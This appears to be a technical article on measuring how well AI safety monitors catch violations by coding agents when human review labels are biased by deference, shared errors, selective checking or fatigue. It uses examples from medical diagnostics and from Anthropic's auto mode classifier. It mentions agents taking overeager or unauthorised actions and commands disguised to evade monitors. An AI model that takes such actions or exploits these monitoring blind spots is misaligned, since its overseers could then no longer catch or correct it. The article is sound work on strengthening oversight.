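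Measured prevalence rises from 2% to 2.6%, even though the reviewer misses a fifth of the violations. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the formula for this bias as (1 − *b*)(1 − *π*) − (1 − *a*)*π*, which here is the reviewer's 98 false alarms minus 40 misses per 10,000 transcripts. A developer could therefore overestimate how often the agents misbehave and underestimate the share of violations the monitor catches.

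The same effects appear when the condition is common. In *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) considered a hypothetical test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used on patients of whom 20% have typhoid. They first compared it with blood culture, which they assumed misses half of all cases but never gives a false positive. The test's measured sensitivity was still 80%, but its measured specificity fell to 82%. They then compared it with a reference standard that was right 85% of the time for both sick and healthy patients. This standard finds many more of the sick patients than blood culture does, but the test's measured sensitivity against it was only 51%.

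### Copied verdicts

Now suppose the reviewer sees the monitor's verdict. With probability *d*, the deference rate, the reviewer copies it. Otherwise the reviewer judges the transcript as before. Two formulas follow:

measured precision = *d* + (1 − *d*) × (precision measured without copying)

measured sensitivity = [*dF* + (1 − *d*)*J*] / [*dF* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

*F* is the share of transcripts the monitor flags (here 4.34%). *L* is the share the reviewer would label "violation" without seeing the monitor's verdict (2.58%). *J* is the share in both groups (1.15%).

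| Deference rate | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Measured precision | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 96.7% | 26% | 138 |
| 0.2 | 61% | 97.4% | 41% | 181 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 98.3% | 63% | 246 |
| 0.8 | 93% | 99.3% | 85% | 311 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 354 |
| True values | 70% | 97.0% | 32% | |

When the reviewer copies the monitor's verdicts, the monitor appears more accurate but the labels get worse. The monitor makes 354 mistakes on the 10,000 transcripts and the reviewer working alone makes 138, so a copied verdict is more likely to be wrong than the label it replaces.

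At a deference rate of about one third, measured sensitivity is 70%, which is correct only because the reviewer's false alarms lower it by as much as deference raises it. Measured precision at that rate is 51%, well above the true 32%. At a rate of about 8%, measured precision would be correct, but measured sensitivity would be 52%. The two figures are never both correct at the same deference rate, so a developer who confirmed one by other means could not assume that the other was correct.

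Some of the radiology experiments allow a rough estimate of *d*, because the same people read the same images with and without AI. In the model, a reviewer who sees a wrong verdict is right 1 − *d* times as often as without it. Working alone, Taib and colleagues' readers caught 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. With the AI they caught 39%, which implies a *d* of about 0.45. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, the session in which the AI results were kept implies about 0.3 for wrong "normal" results and 0.7 for wrong "abnormal" ones. These estimates come from a handful of readers, and reviewing transcripts may differ from reading images, but they suggest that the middle of the table is more realistic than either end.

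A single deference rate is also too simple, since reviewers may trust the monitor's passes more than its flags. If the reviewer copied 80% of the passes and none of the flags, measured sensitivity would be 80% and measured precision 26%. Precision would not reveal the deference. The developer would conclude that the monitor is thorough but raises too many alarms, when it misses 30% of violations.

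In practice, how often reviewers defer to the monitor probably also varies with the difficulty of the transcript. If they copy its verdict mostly on hard transcripts, a low average rate of copying could leave as many of the monitor's misses undetected as a higher rate spread evenly across all transcripts.

### Incorporation bias

In medicine, incorporation bias occurs when a test's result helps determine the diagnosis used to evaluate the test. *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Worster and Carpenter, 2008) discusses a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect faults in children's shunts, which are tubes that drain excess fluid from around the brain. The study counted a shunt as faulty if a neurosurgeon decided to operate on it. The surgeons had almost certainly used the scans to decide, so the study probably overestimated the scans' sensitivity.

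*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) uses the same name for any failure to hide a test result from the experts who make the diagnosis. In one example, two cardiologists reviewed patients' records, including chest X-rays, to decide who had acute heart failure. An enlarged heart on the X-ray turned out to be the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues point out that this shows only how much weight the cardiologists gave to heart size. When reviewers have seen a monitor's verdicts, the monitor's score against their labels likewise partly measures how persuasive the verdicts were.

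Worster and Carpenter add that a biased study can still be informative. The scans for faulty shunts performed poorly even with the bias in their favour, so their true performance was probably worse still. The same reasoning is unsafe for monitors when violations are rare, since a monitor can then score below its true performance even with reviewers who saw its verdicts. At a deference rate of 0.2, the example monitor's measured sensitivity is 61%, below its true 70%, because the reviewer's own false alarms lower the measured figure more than copying the monitor's verdicts raises it.

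### Cases that are hard for both

A reviewer who never sees the verdict can still make the same mistakes as the monitor, because some transcripts are harder than others. Suppose half of the 200 violations are blatant, and both the monitor and the reviewer catch all of them. Of the 100 subtle ones, the monitor catches 40 and the reviewer 60, and their errors within this group are unrelated. Their overall rates are still 70% and 80%. But they now catch 124 of the same violations, instead of the 112 expected if their errors were unrelated across all 200. If the reviewer raises no false alarms, the monitor's measured sensitivity is 124 out of 160, or 78%.

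Harmless transcripts can also fool both the monitor and the reviewer. Suppose 490 of them look suspicious, perhaps because the agent opened a password file with the user's permission, and that all the false alarms come from this group. If the monitor flags 60% of the group (its usual 294 false alarms) and the reviewer mislabels 20% (the usual 98), they would share about 59 false alarms, compared with three if their errors were unrelated. Together, the shared misses and shared false alarms raise the measured precision from 26% to 42% and the measured sensitivity from 45% to 71%, which is again almost right by coincidence.

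Subtil and colleagues show that shared errors add one term to the measured sensitivity:

added sensitivity = [*πξ* + (1 − *π*)*ε*] / *L*

Here *ξ* (xi) is a covariance that measures how much more often the monitor and the reviewer both answer "violation" on actual violations than they would if their errors were unrelated. *ε* (epsilon) is the same measure for harmless transcripts. In the example, *ξ* is 0.06 and *ε* is 0.0057. The shared misses add about five percentage points and the shared false alarms add about 22. The false alarms have the larger effect, despite their much smaller covariance, because 98% of the transcripts are harmless.

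The term can also be negative. Subtil and colleagues mention medical tests that each pick up a different group of patients. Similarly, if a monitor were good at spotting disguised commands and its reviewer were better at questions of consent, they would tend to catch different violations. Such a reviewer would be valuable for safety, but calibrating against their labels would underestimate the monitor's sensitivity.

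Kohn and colleagues expect errors in the same direction to be more common in medicine, since mild or early disease is hard for any test to find. They cite a study of 212 patients with severe coughs, 27 of whom had whooping cough. A genetic test found ten of the 27, a true sensitivity of 37%. The traditional method of growing the bacteria in a laboratory found eight, and the genetic test was positive for five of those. The genetic test's sensitivity was therefore 63% when measured against the laboratory method. If the two tests' errors were unrelated, both tests would have found about three of the same patients, though with so few people the difference between three and five could be partly due to chance.

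Shared misses can greatly raise measured sensitivity even when the correlation is moderate. In Storey and colleagues' typhoid example, a correlation of 0.4 between the new test and blood culture among infected patients raised the measured sensitivity from 80% to 96%. In the real studies they reviewed, genetic tests detected 96% of typhoid cases, but those studies used blood culture to define a case. Blood culture finds only about half of infections, so nobody can tell from these studies how well the genetic tests detect the other half.

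### Re-scoring Anthropic's classifier

An Anthropic experiment with 1,053 testers provides data on whether people and classifiers tend to miss the same dangerous commands. It compared the testers' decisions on planted dangerous commands with those of the auto mode classifier. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

| | Testers blocked | Testers approved | Total |
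|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Every command was dangerous, so the classifier's true sensitivity on this set is 937 out of 1,053, or 89%. If a developer treated the testers' decisions as the truth, the classifier's measured sensitivity would be 137 out of 143, or 96%. Its 800 other correct blocks would count as false alarms, so its measured precision would be 15% instead of 100%. The 110 dangerous commands that neither the classifier nor the testers stopped would count as correct approvals.

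The testers could not raise false alarms on this set, and they were answering ordinary permission prompts, so the rise from 89% to 96% probably occurred because they and the classifier found the same commands hard to judge. The classifier blocked 96% of the commands that testers blocked and 88% of those they approved. If their errors had been independent, both would have blocked about 127 of the same commands, and a result as high as 137 would be unlikely. However, this calculation treats the 1,053 cases as independent. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one or two obvious ones could account for the difference.

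The testers were also unusually poor reviewers. They missed 86% of the dangerous commands, and trained staff would probably mislabel far fewer of the classifier's correct blocks. Anthropic avoided the problem by planting commands it already knew were dangerous. A developer doesn't have that knowledge about ordinary traffic, and one who relied on similar reviewers would have no sign that most of the "false alarms" were correct blocks.

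### Selective labelling and rechecking

Measured accuracy can be wrong even when every label is right. Suppose the developer gets perfect labels for all 434 flagged transcripts and for 434 others picked at random from those the monitor passed. The second group would contain about three violations. If the developer pooled the two groups, the monitor's measured sensitivity would be 98% and its measured specificity 59%. Kohn and colleagues call this partial verification bias. Their most extreme example is a study of appendicitis that included only children who had undergone surgery. In that study, pain in the lower right of the abdomen had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 5%, largely because children without that pain rarely had surgery.

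The developer can correct this by counting each sampled pass 22 times, since it stands for 22 of the 9,566 transcripts the monitor passed. But this also multiplies the reviewer's errors. If the labels were otherwise perfect, one false alarm by the reviewer among the 434 sampled passes would lower the measured sensitivity from 70% to 63%.

Teams also try to repair labels by rechecking the cases where the model and the reviewer disagree. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) did this for two language models. Ten of o3-mini's 35 apparent errors turned out to be the annotators' mistakes, as did 13 of GPT-4o's 31. Counting those answers as correct would raise o3-mini's accuracy to 87.5% and GPT-4o's to 91%. The researchers considered it premature to accept these figures, because the annotators might also have been wrong where the models agreed with them.

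Medical statisticians call the method discrepant analysis. According to Subtil and colleagues, most of the literature on it advises against it, and the US Food and Drug Administration considers it inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity. They compared it with other methods and found that it can be the best available option in some circumstances.

The running example shows why opinions differ. Suppose a flawless expert rereads every transcript on which the monitor and the label disagree. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the monitor's, there are 462 such transcripts, and correcting their labels raises the measured sensitivity from 45% to 75%, which is much closer to the true 70%.

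With a deference rate of 0.5, the reviewer and the monitor disagree on only 231 transcripts, and having an expert correct those labels moves the measured sensitivity from 79% to 92%, further from the truth. The expert removes 48 of the reviewer's false alarms on transcripts the monitor passed, which had lowered the measured sensitivity. But the expert never sees the monitor's 148 false alarms that the reviewer accepted or the 36 violations that both passed. When the reviewer copies the monitor's mistakes, the two agree, so even a perfect recheck of disagreements can't find those mistakes.

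### Why the counts do not reveal the cause

A developer who compares a monitor's verdicts with reviewers' labels gets four counts, one for each combination of verdict (flagged or passed) and label ("violation" or "harmless"). The counts produced at a deference rate of 0.5 could also have come from a perfect reviewer assessing a different monitor, one with a sensitivity of 79% and a precision of 63%, on transcripts of which 3.5% were violations. The developer therefore can't tell from the counts alone whether the monitor is good or whether it is mediocre and reviewers copy its verdicts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* makes the related point that when reviewers' reliability is unknown, one label per case is generally not enough to determine accuracy without further assumptions.

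Adding reviewers may not make a label more reliable if they share a bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, use the term "aliasing" for a check whose result is equally likely whether a label is right or a shared bias supports a wrong one. They prove that methods that treat each approval as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Suppose a label has an 80% chance of being right, and reviewers approve 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. Five independent approvals raise the chance that the label is right to 99.9%. But if one misleading feature of the transcript decides all five answers, the last four add no information, and the chance is 92%.

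Tests based on agreement between people have a similar limit. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing one human annotation per item with a model's and checking whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. The test is a sensible way to decide whether a model can replace a typical annotator when human judgement defines the right answer. But whether an agent deleted files without permission is partly a matter of fact, and a monitor that repeated the reviewers' shared mistakes would do well on the test.

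### The direction of each error

In the table below, the reviewer makes only one kind of error at a time, to separate the effects. Misses and false alarms occur at the same rates as above. In the copying cases, the reviewer copies the monitor's verdict on either half of its flags or half of its passes.

| Reviewer's error | Sensitivity (true 70%) | Specificity (true 97.0%) | Precision (true 32%) | Prevalence (true 2.0%) |
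|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses unrelated to the monitor's | Correct, 70% | Slightly low, 96.7% | Low, 26% | Low, 1.6% |
| False alarms unrelated to the monitor's | Low, 48% | Correct, 97.0% | Slightly high, 33% | High, 3.0% |
| Copied flags | High, 83% | High, 98.5% | High, 66% | High, 3.5% |
| Copied passes | High, 82% | Almost correct, 97.0% | Correct, 32% | Low, 1.7% |
| Misses on the same subtle violations | High, 78% | Slightly low, 96.8% | Low, 29% | Low, 1.6% |
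| False alarms on the same suspicious transcripts | Slightly low, 67% | High, 97.6% | High, 46% | High, 3.0% |

The measured sensitivity in the last row is too low because the monitor flags only 60% of the harmless transcripts that the reviewer mislabels as harmful. It would be too high if the monitor flagged more than 70% of them.

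## How distorted labels change thresholds, corrected rates and retraining

Developers use a monitor's measured accuracy to decide whether to run it, where to set its threshold and how to estimate the number of violations in unlabelled traffic. Errors in the labels affect all three decisions, as well as the monitor itself if developers train it on those labels.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a developer will run a monitor only if at least half of its flags are real violations. The example monitor has a true precision of 32% and should fail. If the reviewer copies half of its verdicts, its measured precision is 63% and it passes. It would pass at any deference rate above about 0.32. The monitor would also wrongly pass a requirement to catch 75% of violations, because its true sensitivity is 70% but its measured sensitivity is 79%. That mistake is probably worse, since the developer would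 think the monitor was missing a fifth of violations when it was missing nearly a third.

The table below extends the example to other thresholds. The scores are invented, but they match the earlier totals at the current threshold of 0.6. In the fifth column, the reviewer sees the verdict at 0.6 and copies it half the time. In the last column, a tired reviewer who doesn't see the verdict has become stricter about what counts as a violation. This reviewer correctly labels 60% of violations, down from 80%, and wrongly labels 0.2% of harmless transcripts as violations, down from 1%.

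| Threshold | Transcripts flagged | True sensitivity | True precision | Precision with half the verdicts copied | Precision with a tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 954 | 80% | 17% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 434 | 70% | 32% | 63% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 210 | 55% | 52% | 71% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30% | 86% | 84% | 51% |

With true labels, the developer would choose 0.8, the lowest threshold in the table that meets the 50% rule. With copied labels, the developer would stay at 0.6 and send reviewers 224 more transcripts, of which only 30 contain violations. With the tired reviewer's labels, the developer would raise the threshold to 0.9, because the reviewer has dismissed so many correct alarms that 0.8 seems to fail the rule. The monitor would then catch 60 violations instead of 110.

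Copied labels also tend to make whatever threshold is already in use look right. Violations make up 13% of the transcripts that score between 0.6 and 0.8, and 4% of those between 0.4 and 0.6. If reviewers copy half of the monitor's verdicts, they label 56% of the first group and 2% of the second as violations. The labels show a sharp boundary at 0.6 only because the monitor's verdict changes there.

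Suppose the developer picks the threshold with the highest F1, the combination of precision and recall that *ObjexMT* used. With true labels, the best threshold is 0.8, where F1 is 0.54, compared with 0.44 at 0.6. With copied labels, 0.6 looks best, with an F1 of 0.70 compared with 0.54 at 0.8. Another developer might consider one missed violation as bad as 30 false alarms, and so want to flag any range of scores in which more than one transcript in 31 is a violation. The right threshold is then 0.4, but copied labels would still lead the developer to choose 0.6. Both developers would choose the right threshold if the same reviewer labelled the transcripts without seeing the verdict, so the reviewer's own errors don't cause the problem. A deference rate of just over 10% is enough to change the first developer's choice.

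### Correcting the violation rate

The example monitor flags 4.34% of transcripts, more than twice the true violation rate of 2%. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and in 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a standard correction. The flag rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

flag rate = *sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*)

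Here *s* is the monitor's sensitivity, *c* its specificity and *π* the prevalence. Solving for *π* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

*π* = (flag rate + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

With the true error rates, the corrected rate is (0.0434 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0134 / 0.67, which is 2%. The numerator is the 4.34% of transcripts that the monitor flagged minus the 3% it would flag even if there were no violations. The denominator is the share of violations the monitor flags minus the share of harmless transcripts it flags.

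*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (ICML 2026) applies this correction to model judges and adds a confidence interval. The interval accounts for chance variation in both the unlabelled cases and the human-labelled cases used to estimate the judge's error rates. In simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

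The correction is unreliable when the condition is rare, because a small error in the assumed specificity can change the result substantially. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The test's specificity came from a separate study of only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. If none had tested positive, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been below zero. The example monitor's corrected violation rate is also sensitive to specificity. It would be 0.5% if the developer believed the specificity was 96% instead of 97%, and 3.4% if the developer believed it was 98%.

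### Why the correction returns the reviewers' own rate

When reviewers copy half their verdicts from the monitor, the developer measures a sensitivity of 79.3% and a specificity of 98.3%. With these figures, the formula gives a violation rate of 3.46%, exactly the share of transcripts the reviewers labelled as violations. This would happen with any set of labels from the same traffic, because the measured error rates compare the monitor's flags with the labels, so the formula recovers the violation rate in the labels. It corrects for the monitor's disagreements with the reviewers but keeps every mistake the reviewers made, including those they copied from the monitor.

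The developer could not detect this error from the confidence interval. If the developer had labels for 10,000 transcripts and applied the correction to a million others, the 95% interval would run from about 3.1% to 3.8%. With 100,000 labels, it would narrow to about 3.3% to 3.6%. The true rate of 2% is outside both intervals. The interval measures how much the estimate would vary across new samples labelled by the same kind of reviewer, but those reviewers would also copy the monitor.

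The correction can produce a negative violation rate, which is impossible. Because violations are so rare, a developer might build a calibration set from 100 violations and 100 harmless transcripts. This works if the labels are right, since the monitor's sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents this as an advantage of the method. But suppose a reviewer who never sees the monitor's verdict misses 20 of the violations. Those 20 are labeled harmless, along with 99 transcripts that really are harmless, and the monitor flags about 17 of these 119. Its measured false alarm rate is then 14%, far above the 4.34% of ordinary traffic that it flags for any reason, and the corrected violation rate is −18%. Edwards and colleagues explain that a negative estimate means the error rates and the observed rate are incompatible, a warning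 that a developer would lose by rounding the estimate up to zero.

Even correct labels can distort a corrected rate if they come from a different population. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied judges whose error rates were measured on one model's answers and reused for another's. The correction divides any mismatch in the error rates by *s* + *c* − 1, so a mismatch causes a larger error when the judge is weak. For one judge on biology questions, the divisor was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one comparison, reusing the error rates made the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that made the result look conclusive. The questions had an answer key, so reviewer error did not contribute. A monitor calibrated on one generation of agents could fail in the same way on the next.

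Developers can also apply the formula to the human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* does this by replacing the judge's error rates with the reviewer's. If reviewers see verdicts, their error rates must be measured under the same conditions. The example reviewer catches 80% of violations and correctly passes 99% of harmless transcripts when working alone. Using those rates to correct the 3.46% figure gives 3.1%. When the reviewer copies half the verdicts, the real rates are 75% and 98%, which give the correct 2%.

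Reviewers' error rates also vary with how hard the cases are. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of automated alarms for faults in industrial machinery, corrected human labels in this way. In a blind test on hard cases, the reviewers' false positive rate was 58%. The researchers assumed rates of 5% to 10% for groups of alarms that were easy to judge and 15% to 30% for a group with many hard cases, then checked how much their conclusions depended on these assumptions. A range is more honest than a single corrected figure when nobody has properly measured the reviewers' error rates. A blind audit sample can provide better estimates of those rates.

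### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It counts a violation as 1 and anything else as 0, then adjusts the flag rate by the average difference between the label and the verdict:

estimated prevalence = flag rate on unlabelled cases + average of (label − verdict) on labelled cases

With true labels, the average difference in the example is −2.34 percentage points, which brings the raw flag rate of 4.34% down to 2%. A copied label always equals the verdict, so it adds nothing to the correction. With half the verdicts copied, the difference shrinks to −0.88 points and the estimate is again 3.46%. If reviewers copied every verdict, the method would return the raw flag rate.

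Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this method gives more precise estimates than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. The method requires labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, including in how often violations occur. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased even when the model's predictions are biased. Both papers treat the human label as the quantity to estimate, so neither result protects against reviewers' mistakes.

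A refined version weights the verdicts to make the estimate as precise as possible, giving them more weight the more closely they match the labels. With plenty of unlabelled traffic, the best weight for the example monitor is 0.32 on true labels and 0.62 on the half-copied ones. The half-copied labels would make the monitor seem to reduce the variance of the estimate by about half compared with using the labels alone, but the real reduction is about a fifth. A developer might conclude that fewer human labels were needed.

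### When people review only the flags

All these methods need labels on transcripts the monitor did not flag. If reviewers see only flagged transcripts, every violation they find is one the monitor caught, so its measured sensitivity is 100% no matter how many it misses. This is an extreme case of verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive check.

Precision is easier to estimate. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if only the test result determines who is checked, the share of positive results that are correct remains unbiased. It can become biased if other information also affects who is checked. At Anthropic, other models filter the monitor's flags before people read about 50 a week. Even perfect labels on those 50 wouldn't show the original monitor's precision, because the filters presumably pass on the flags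 that look most serious.

Begg and Greenes developed the usual correction. It takes the share of violations among the reviewed transcripts in each group and applies it to the whole group:

corrected sensitivity = *Fv* / (*Fv* + *Pw*)

*F* and *P* are the numbers of flagged and passed transcripts, and *v* and *w* are the shares of human-reviewed transcripts in each group that contain violations. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and biopsies of 75 of these find 50 cancers. The other 400 have normal scans, and biopsies of 40 of these find five cancers. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%. But if cancer is as common in each whole group as in its biopsied patients, about 67 patients with abnormal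 scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, and the corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The result depends heavily on those five patients. With two missed cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with none it would be 100%. In Cronin and Vickers's simulations, giving the definitive test to a tenth of the people in a study of 5,000 measured the screening test's overall accuracy about as precisely as giving it to everyone in a study of 100.

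A monitor's developer would face similar uncertainty. Suppose reviewers correctly label all 434 flags and a random 1,000 of the passed transcripts. The 1,000 would contain about six violations on average, which would give a corrected sensitivity of 71%. But the sample could easily contain as few as two violations or as many as twelve by chance, and the estimate would then be 88% or 55%. If reviewers copied half of the monitor's "no violation" verdicts, they would find only about three of the six, and the estimate would be 83%.

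The correction also assumes that, within each group, whether a case is reviewed does not depend on whether it is a violation. Suppose the only labeled passed transcripts are 20 that employees reported, and ten of those are violations. Begg and Greenes's method would then estimate that half of all 9,566 passed transcripts are violations and that the monitor catches about 3% of violations.

Even in a well-run study, a corrected rate can depend on a single label. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analysed a trial of three screening tests for prostate cancer. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because a computer system had spotted something on his scan. The correction applied his result to the other 220. The sensitivity estimates barely changed, which suggests that his biopsy found no significant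 cancer. If it had, the method would have inferred 220 more cases. The paper recommends biopsies for a random share of the people who test negative.

### What Anthropic's 17% miss rate measures

Verification bias affects the best-known figure for Claude Code's auto mode, which is that its classifier allowed 17% of real overeager actions. Anthropic could include an action among the 52 overeager actions only if an employee had refused it or someone had flagged it afterwards. The 17% is therefore an estimate of how often the classifier misses dangerous actions that somebody noticed.

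The miss rate for unnoticed actions is probably higher, because a command that looks innocent to a programmer may also look innocent to the classifier. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports this. The classifier missed 11% of all the dangerous commands but only 4% of those that testers refused, so a test set built from refusals would have understated its miss rate by more than half. But the 4% figure is based on only six misses, and Anthropic's employees may notice more than the testers did.

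The 52 actions could also be unusually difficult. If an earlier version of the classifier was already running in some of the sessions, it would have blocked the obvious cases, and the actions flagged afterwards would mostly be ones it had missed. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened. Some of the employees' refusals may be debatable, since most of the misses depended on whether the user had consented. If three of the roughly nine misses were really authorised, the miss rate would be 12%.

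Anthropic's other miss rates depend just as much on how the test cases were assembled. When Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, the classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate much higher than 17%, partly because the classifier doesn't check some file edits. None of these figures measures how many dangerous actions get through in ordinary use, which would require examining a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed.

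### Training a monitor on its own mistakes

Developers may use labels to improve a monitor as well as to measure it, either by training it on labelled transcripts or by putting some in its prompt as examples. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that when people correct a judge after seeing its answer, feeding their corrections back to the judge contaminates the signal that should have improved it.

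In the running example, a reviewer who copies half the verdicts produces 346 "violation" labels, of which only 150 are right. Most of the others are the monitor's false alarms, which the reviewer accepted, so retraining the monitor on these labels would reinforce many of its false alarms.

Retraining could also spread those false alarms to new cases. Suppose again that all 294 false alarms come from a group of 490 harmless transcripts that look suspicious. Reviewers who never saw the monitor's verdicts would label about five of the 490 as violations, while reviewers who copied half the verdicts would label 149. A monitor retrained on the second set of labels might then flag the other 196 transcripts too, because they look much like the 294 it already flagged. Its total flags would rise from 434 to 630 without catching any more violations.

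Tired reviewers can cause the opposite problem. If they dismiss most of the correct flags on one rare kind of violation, such as commands disguised to evade a monitor, the retrained monitor learns to treat those violations as harmless and stops flagging them. If people review only flagged transcripts, no new labels will correct the mistake. This is probably the more dangerous loop, because people notice extra false alarms, but violations that the monitor no longer flags never reach the review queue.

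*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) proposes learning from reviewers' approvals and rejections. Thresholds would adapt to these decisions, and a model would suggest new rules based on missed cases. An action that reviewers always approve may well be safe, but the reviewers may also have stopped reading. In Anthropic's experiment, the record of these decisions would have included 910 dangerous commands marked as approved.

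Turan would test the new rules before using them, which is a sensible precaution if the test labels come from outside the review queue. If the labels come from the same queue, a monitor that has learned the reviewers' mistakes will score better than one that hasn't. Neither Turan nor *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* measured such a feedback loop, so it is unknown how quickly one would develop in a real monitor.

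### More flags can mean fewer catches

Extra flags also add to the workload, which can make reviewers less accurate. Turan simulated this with 125 proposed actions by coding agents. A model gave most of them risk scores, while fixed rules scored the clear cases. Any action above a threshold went to a simulated human reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until reaching a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

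| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer about two-thirds of the actions was safer than sending all of them. Sending fewer let more dangerous actions run without review, and sending more left the reviewer too tired to catch them.

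Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from this assumption. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would be safest. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh and never recovers with rest. The exact percentages shouldn't guide practice, because Turan chose mostly difficult cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous. In ordinary traffic, the best share to escalate would probably be far lower.

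We can apply the same curve to the running example. Suppose one reviewer handles all the flags in random order and begins to tire after 200. At a threshold of 0.4, the monitor flags 160 violations and the reviewer catches about 62 of them. The reviewer catches 85 of 140 at 0.6, about 109 of 110 at 0.8, and all 60 at 0.9. The reviewer catches the most violations at 0.8, so that is the best threshold here, although a lower one would be better with enough rested reviewers. A developer can't choose a threshold from the monitor's accuracy alone, because the threshold also affects the reviewers' accuracy.

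Anthropic's experiment gives some idea of how steep a real decline might be. The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked was about 70% lower after 50 or more prompts than early in a session. Turan's reviewer loses 80% of their accuracy over 40 reviews once fatigue begins. The two declines are roughly similar in speed, but the testers started from a far lower level, and fatigue may not explain all of their decline.

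If retraining raised the number of flags from 434 to 630, as in the example above, the reviewer who tires after 200 would catch about 67 of the 140 flagged violations instead of 85. The other 73 would go into the next training set labelled as harmless.

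## Blind relabelling and randomly hiding the verdict

To find out whether reviewers copied a monitor's verdicts, a developer needs some labels from people who haven't seen those verdicts. In blind relabelling, new reviewers label a sample of old cases again, so the developer can estimate how wrong the existing labels are. In randomised display, the review software hides the verdict on a random share of new cases, so the developer can measure how much the verdict influences reviewers.

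### How blind relabelling works

The developer draws a random sample of labelled cases, including some that the monitor passed. Software removes the monitor's verdict, score and explanation, the first label and the first reviewer's name, and shuffles the cases. A second reviewer labels each transcript. If the two labels differ, the case goes to an adjudicator, who sees the transcript but neither label nor the verdict.

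Breast screening shows why the sample for blind relabelling needs to include cases the first reviewer passed. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers recalled 2,928 of 99,013 women for further tests and found 616 cancers. Second readers, who couldn't see those decisions, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. If they had reread only the cases the first readers recalled, they would have missed all 82.

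Suppose the reviewers in the running example copied half of the monitor's verdicts, and the developer relabels 200 flagged and 1,000 passed transcripts. The new reviewer catches 80% of violations and correctly passes 99% of harmless transcripts, and the adjudicator makes no mistakes. On average, the results are as follows.

| | 200 flagged | 1,000 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 65 | 6 |
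| "Violation" in the first labels | 126 | 7 |
| "Violation" in the new labels | 53 | 15 |
| Disagreements sent to the adjudicator | 85 | 18 |
| "Violation" in the final labels | 64 | 6 |

The monitor's measured precision falls from 63% to 32%, which is the true value. Its measured sensitivity falls from 79% to about 72%, close to the true 70%, once the passed sample is weighted to represent all passed transcripts. Blind relabelling exposes mistakes that the first reviewer copied from the monitor, because the new reviewer has no verdict to copy. Rechecking only the transcripts where the monitor and the first reviewer disagreed would miss those mistakes.

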